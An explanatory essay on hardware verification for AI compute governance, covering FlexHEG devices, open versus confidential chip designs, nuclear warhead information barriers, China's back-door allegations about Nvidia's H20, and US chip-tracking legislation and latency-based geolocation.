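Published RTL would show the Verifier how a chip stores its keys, but not whether the factory kept copies. Petrie and Aarne propose a partial solution for FlexHEG devices, in which each party monitoring the factory would publish its own list of the devices' public keys. Anyone could then compare the lists to find keys certified for devices that never existed, unless all the monitors had missed them. The comparison wouldn't detect stolen copies of real keys, so the monitors would also have to watch how the factory created the keys. The Verifier could calculate the reference values herself by compiling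 the firmware from its source and hashing the result.

Baker and colleagues also include three layers that don't require trusted chips: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. A country could set these up with relatively little preparation. It's hard to know how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and kept the project small. But Baker and colleagues expect governments could get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, so an early agreement would probably have to rely on these three layers.

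### How close are the devices to working?

In August 2024, the FlexHEG team reported that it was trying to build a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts. The unit was to have fully open hardware and software and cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The team didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype measured an accelerator's power use in fine detail, but this was still far from a processor that all the data passes through.

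A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from ready to deploy to speculative. The mechanisms that treaties most need are chips that count their own operations, including FlexHEG. The paper put these on the third step, "requires R&D", which it defines as plausible but without a working prototype. Demonstration units existed, but none was a secure device that a treaty could rely on.

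The taxonomy compares three ways to count operations. The cheapest is to use the counters that accelerators already have for debugging. Someone with access to the firmware could interfere with them, but the counters might still be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

A second approach, also from Petrie, would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across the accelerator, each able to block part of its work. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. But a Verifier would have to inspect most of the accelerator to check that they were all present and unaltered, and nobody can yet do such an inspection in full detail.

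FlexHEG puts the security functions in one separate chip instead. If an attacker defeats that chip, all the protection fails, but the Verifier has much less to inspect, and the designers can publish everything she needs to know about the chip. The taxonomy favours this approach where stakes are high and notes that existing proposals recommend starting from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. It adds that nobody had worked out how much an accelerator would slow down if all its data had to pass through another chip.

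Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for the second half of the decade. They estimated that only firmware updates or parts added to existing servers could meet that date, and that these might take two to four years if all went well. Building the system into new accelerators would take longer, an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips replace older ones in frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the replacement would not be complete before the end of 2028.

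## Must hardware be open for rivals to trust it?

Two rival governments can trust a device without publishing its design, as long as both can examine it as closely as they like. Publication matters more when others also have to rely on the device, such as smaller countries or ordinary customers, who can't send their own inspectors. In either case, the device has to be simple enough to examine. Thirty years of work on inspecting nuclear warheads suggests this is the harder condition to meet.

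### Common knowledge

The best argument for publication comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, in his essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (September 2025). He grants that "secure and verifiable" doesn't mean the same as "open-source", but argues that a closed system can't give people who distrust one another common knowledge that it is secure.

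Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose governments A and B each secretly take apart one of the processors that monitor a treaty, and neither finds anything wrong. Both know the processor is sound, but A doesn't know that B knows. A might expect B to doubt the monitoring and prepare to cheat, so A might prepare to cheat too. If their engineers had taken the processor apart together, each government would have known what the other saw.

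Buterin's argument can be set out in three premises:

1. Parties who distrust one another can safely depend on a shared device only if its security is common knowledge among them.
2. Its security can be common knowledge only if each party can check the device without taking anyone's word, and knows that the others can too.
3. If the design is closed, at least one party has to take somebody's word for what the device contains.

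It follows that such parties can't safely depend on a shared device with a closed design.

The first premise is too strong for everyday uses. A hospital that rents a server only has to satisfy itself that the server is trustworthy. The premise is more plausible for a treaty, where each government's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. Common knowledge also helps when a country makes an accusation. If country A announces that it has found a back door in a secret design, other countries can't tell whether A is right or wants an excuse to leave the treaty. If the design were public, A could point to the circuit and the others could check it.

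The third premise is the weakest, because "closed" can describe either a design that only the maker has seen or one that the maker has shown to every party in confidence. If engineers from two governments study a design together, the governments can have common knowledge of what it contains, and the argument then applies only to people who weren't part of that review.

Publishing a design doesn't show that the manufactured chips match it, so Buterin also proposes that the public inspect randomly chosen chips. For FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest a programme that would give security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. In both cases, people outside the governments could find out for themselves whether the inspections were honest, though they would be checking only a sample of the devices.

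Buterin would start with uses that don't need speed. This makes sense because easily inspected chips tend to be slower, and Harack and colleagues expect AI accelerators to lose the most speed. A voting machine or a device that stores cryptographic keys would lose much less.

### Showing the design in confidence

Baker and colleagues list several ways to deal with an untrusted design. The maker can use published components, publish its own design, or disclose the design in confidence. The Verifier can also avoid the problem by using a designer and factory she already trusts.

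With confidential disclosure, engineers from both governments might read the RTL in a guarded room at the chipmaker's offices and run their own tests on it. They could also rerun the design software to check that the RTL produces the layout. That would take a lot of computing, since companies may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single modern design. Two runs also may not give identical results. If the engineers used the chipmaker's computers, they would have to trust those as well.

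A chipmaker might offer to show the Verifier only the accelerator's root of trust. Baker and colleagues point out that she would then have to confirm that this block controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy, which she can't do by inspecting the block alone.

Companies have strong reasons to refuse even a confidential inspection. According to Harack and colleagues, leading chip manufacturers such as TSMC and leading designers such as Nvidia stay ahead partly because of trade secrets. Their home governments would regard losing those secrets as an economic and perhaps a military risk.

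Keeping inspections confidential would protect the design from most competitors, but under a treaty between the United States and China, the inspectors would come from the country that the company's government most wants to keep it from. Even if they left their notes behind, they would remember what they had read. Neutral inspectors would reduce this risk, but both governments would have to trust them.

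Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may hurt companies less than they fear, because thieves have reportedly already taken many of the leading AI chip designs. That argument is weaker for a company whose newest design hasn't leaked. Companies might also gain customers who value a more thoroughly checked product.

Confidential inspection may satisfy two governments without satisfying anyone else. If both governments wanted a hidden function that lets the police read users' data, their inspectors would find it and say nothing. Aarne and Petrie's plan to use duplicate processors from two rival blocs has a similar weakness, because other countries can rely on it only if they trust the blocs not to collude.

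Governments can also make honest mistakes. Harack and colleagues argue that even the United States and China, working together, might miss a flaw that researchers elsewhere would find. They favour either joint or open development of verification technology, and note that an open design allows large public prizes for finding flaws. Organisers could pay only the first person to report each flaw and raise the prize with each new version, which would encourage researchers to start early and report quickly.

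### The warhead inspector's problem

A nuclear arms treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. They could identify it by its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a system that measures the radiation, keeps the data inside and shows only whether the object passed.

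The host, which owns the warhead, has to be sure that the inspection device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) describes the inspector's worry that the host could get a passing result at will if it built the device and controlled the room.

Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, so that the other can't alter it afterwards. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a solution. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include any part that the other doesn't fully understand. The host checks several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random to use on the warhead, and at least one more to take home and examine.

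Suppose there are ten copies and the host has rigged five. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. Rigging more or fewer copies would lower the host's chance of success. The host would also run a 50% risk that the inspector took home a rigged copy. If she took home three copies instead of one, the host's best chance of success would fall to about 13%.

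MacArthur and colleagues want an open design, documented in enough detail for an outsider to build a copy. But their procedure only requires the design to be open to the two parties, who don't have to publish it. They also assume that both governments want the treaty to succeed, and that the inspector can recognise a rigged copy when she takes one apart.

Modern electronics make that second assumption doubtful. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after almost thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that would satisfy both sides. Many prototypes contained ordinary PC processors, and one ran Windows XP.

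Publishing a device's details hadn't solved the problem either. A British-Norwegian team put its device's software and circuit diagrams online. Kütt and Glaser's first device ran open-source software, but on a modern proprietary processor. They concluded that the underlying difficulty was a lack of trust in the electronics.

The second device used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. A chip this limited leaves little room for hidden software. It is also implausible that its makers planted a back door to defeat an inspection system designed forty years later.

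The old computer was powerful enough for the job. It sorts the radiation into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with a template, recorded earlier from an object that both sides accept as genuine. The score is

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A mismatch in any band raises the score, and the object fails if the score exceeds a limit that the two sides have agreed. Kütt and Glaser tested the device with radioactive cobalt as the genuine object. For the fake, they added a weak caesium source to the cobalt. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. At the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

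The 6502 is not open hardware, because its original design files aren't available. But enthusiasts photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think there may be no processor better understood at that level. So people can understand a chip whose maker hasn't published the design, if the chip is simple enough. The enthusiasts' circuit diagram is public, though, so an inspector from any country can use it, which is close to what Buterin wants.

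An inspector would still need to check that the chip is a real 6502 and not a modern imitation in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to try X-ray microscopy, or to find a way of confirming the chip's age. They also built two new circuit cards to connect the radiation detector to the computer. They published the designs, but the cards are too new for the argument from age to apply.

An AI accelerator can't be forty years old, so the age argument won't help with it. A weaker version might help with the small devices that check the accelerator. If both governments bought ordinary parts made before anyone had proposed the treaty, a saboteur would have had to guess how the parts would be used.

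Another approach is to divide the work. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a device in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector writes its firmware. Each side also supplies a separate part for communicating with users. The host can trust the hardware and the inspector can trust the firmware, because each made its own. But the host's hardware might not run the firmware faithfully, so the inspector would still want to examine the hardware. Cankaya's design for AI data centres goes further by avoiding shared chips almost entirely.

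### Does publishing a design help attackers?

Cryptographers' standard answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. This principle also suits the logic of a security chip. For example, OpenTitan's RTL is public, but each chip has its own secret keys.

The principle is harder to apply to tamper protection. A mesh of fine wires has no obvious key, and a drawing of it would show an attacker where to drill. Keeping the drawing secret could at least slow him down and make him ruin a few devices. But engineers can give an enclosure something like a key. Harack and colleagues mention enclosures with physical unclonable functions, which are tiny random differences between units that nobody can reproduce. If the device derives its secret from those differences, drilling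 through the enclosure should destroy the secret. The designers could then publish the drawings, because they wouldn't show the pattern in any particular unit.

Secrecy has a poor record of protecting chips already on the market. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Most of these technologies are closed. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of.

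Closed designs also seem to get less outside testing. Academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. At the time, Nvidia had no programme that paid people for reporting flaws, and companies that had one seldom offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. By contrast, soon after the Baochip's RTL became public, an unpaid reader spotted a possible weakness in the chip's encryption circuit.

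This evidence favours openness, but it isn't a fair test, because there are few open security chips and they attract unusually keen volunteers. An attacker can also read a published design and keep any flaws they find secret.

That matters more for hardware than for software, because companies usually can't repair a flaw in silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. So the best time to publish a design is before the factory makes the chips, when designers can still fix the mistakes researchers find. Publishing the design of a chip already in millions of servers carries more risk.

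### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia had designed this AI accelerator to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it referred to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

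Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either, and that building in such features would be a gift to hackers.

China could have settled the matter by demonstrating a back door, but Nvidia had the much harder task of showing that none existed. Harack and colleagues note that verifying such a claim often requires an exhaustive search for every way it could be false.

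Nvidia could have begun by showing Chinese engineers the RTL and the firmware's source code. That would have addressed design soundness, but it would also have revealed Nvidia's designs to a country with competing chipmakers and probably required the US government's permission. The engineers would also have needed a reproducible build of the firmware.

Chinese laboratories could have taken some H20s apart to check that they were manufactured to match the design, but this would have been slow even if they had the layout. The H20 is also a cut-down version of a more powerful chip, so it contains a lot of circuitry that Nvidia has switched off. An inspector would expect to find unused circuits, which would make a suspicious block harder to recognise.

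The most practical evidence would have come from the data centre's network. A chip has to exchange signals with the outside world to report its location or receive an order to shut down, and its owner controls the cables. A Chinese company could have put some H20s on an isolated network, recorded everything they tried to send, and blocked it. This would have needed no help from Nvidia and given reasonable protection against remote control, but it wouldn't have revealed a shutdown timer that needs no signal, or a trigger hidden in ordinary data.

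A published design would have let engineers in other countries judge the accusation, which is the benefit Buterin has in mind. But it might not have changed either government's position. China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to remain suspicious whatever the evidence showed.

### Tracking chips by law

The congressional proposal that worried China was probably the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties had introduced that May. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes its main clause, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report problems such as disabled tracking.

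The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a new push in both parties for tighter export controls. One cause was the allegation that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

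Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

Nvidia has started tracking chips itself with Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the program if they want to become official partners. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reports that Nvidia then extended the requirement to all specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States.

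A chip can be located without a satellite receiver by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between it and several reference servers, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would extend that only to 1,500 kilometres, and the nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can only make the chip seem farther away, by delaying the answer.

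The method assumes that the answer came from the chip. Nvidia's program signs its measurements with a credential built into each GPU, CafeF reports. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a computer in Singapore to sign the answers while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors in 2025, though that doesn't show they could do the same with Nvidia's GPUs. A smuggler could also choose not to run the program. The authorities would then know only that a chip had stopped reporting, and somebody would have to go and look for it.

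Openness could help the chip's owner here. When Nvidia announced the tracking software in December 2025, it said it planned to publish the source code of the part that customers install. An owner who compiled that code herself could confirm that it reported only what Nvidia said it would. She still couldn't check the GPU's firmware this way.

As tracking spreads, foreign buyers may find it harder to accept Nvidia's denial that the H20 has a back door. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it can locate its AI chips, according to an article on the Greek site Techblog (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *NVIDIA*). This doesn't contradict the denial, because a program that the customer installs is not a back door. But the Chip Security Act would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, and buyers in China could reasonably ask whether a later chip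 will contain a safeguard they can't remove.
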